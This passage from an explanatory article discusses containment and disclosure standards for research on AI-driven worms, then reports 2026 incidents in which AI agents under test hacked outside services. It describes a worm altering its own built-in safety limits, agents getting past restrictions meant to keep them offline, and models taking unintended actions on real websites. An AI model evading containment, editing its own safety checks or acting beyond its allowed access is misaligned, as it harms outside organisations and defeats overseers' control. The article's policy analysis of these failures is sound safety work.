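Guan and colleagues found that existing university procedures did not cover this kind of research, so the university and the team had to design new ones. They had some guidance, including the ethics rules of USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, under which authors should consider whom a paper might harm. The team now wants shared standards for containing experiments and for deciding what to publish.

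Its main proposal on containment is for independent experts to review the plan separately from the scientific findings. Minimum standards would cover isolating the network, monitoring the experiment and shutting it down. To prevent an escape, the experts would have to review the plan before the experiment starts. Journals and conferences usually see a paper after the work is over, so universities or their funders would probably have to arrange the review.

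The worm sometimes altered its built-in safety limits, although it stayed inside the isolated network. Guan and colleagues conclude that containment must depend on controls the AI system cannot reach. A reviewer could check for such controls without knowing the attack methods.

The team wants common criteria for what to redact and a standard way to share the rest with vetted researchers. Each research group now makes these decisions for itself, as this one did, and a less careful group could publish everything. The team suggests borrowing from biosecurity and from how researchers disclose software flaws.

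Delaying publication of a software flaw gives the maker time to fix it. Nobody can issue a fix for the discovery that small models can drive worms, so if publication were delayed, there would be no clear point at which to end the delay. The Canadian authorities that heard about the worm in advance could prepare for the threat but could not remove it.

Biosecurity is a closer comparison, because its reviewers also have to weigh knowledge that can be used both to prevent harm and to cause it. Some assess experiments that could make a virus more dangerous, and can ask for changes before the work begins. But dangerous biology usually needs specialised materials and laboratories, which gives institutions some control over who does it, whereas AI worm research needs a downloaded model and a GPU. Review would make university research safer but wouldn't affect criminals.

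### The July 2026 testing incidents

The preprint discussed containment mainly as a problem for academic researchers. Within two months, AI agents that much larger organisations were testing had affected real outside systems.

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). By 29 July OpenAI had raised its count of compromised services to four (Alspach, 2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*). The agents got past test restrictions meant to keep them off the internet.

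OpenAI conceded in an August report that it could have reacted sooner and prevented the break-in, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The failure was therefore partly one of supervision. Stronger barriers would have helped, and so would acting on the early signs.

AISI's agents acted against real people and organisations the same month. The test ran with internet access switched on, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), so the agents did not have to break out first. Even an otherwise secure barrier around the test machines would not have helped if the testers had deliberately left a way through it.

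Other companies disclosed similar problems. BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) lists three organisations that Anthropic's models hacked during testing, three companies that Google's Gemini hacked, and one that a Meta model hacked.

The Toronto team's record looks better compared with these incidents, because its network contained the worm through 15 week-long runs. But the worm used a small model from 2025, and a network that can contain that model might not contain a stronger one. Guan and colleagues had already written that their precautions were sufficient for this work and that future experiments would need more layers of protection.

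In October, 420 scientists, including Papernot, signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). The letter attributes the incidents partly to unpredictable models and partly to lapses in ordinary security practice. It calls on organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of hacking to keep those models disconnected from the internet by default, a practice called airgapping.

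Airgapping would have addressed both the OpenAI and the AISI incidents, but it makes some tests less realistic because researchers can't observe how an agent behaves online. The Toronto team partly solved this by storing copies of the software packages the worm might try to download, so that the worm appeared to have internet access. That works for a worm on a company network, but imitating enough of the internet for an agent whose task is to search it would be much harder.

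The letter therefore also proposes an international body to set standards for tests that need a connection. Organisations would have to report containment failures to this body, which would record them, and the reports would eventually become public. In the OpenAI case, the victim announced the attack before the company responsible did. Mandatory reporting would make the public less dependent on victims to notice and disclose attacks. No such body appeared to exist by early December 2026.

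At least one company had changed its practice by then. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). This is close to what the letter recommends for testing, but Anthropic did it voluntarily and could reverse it.
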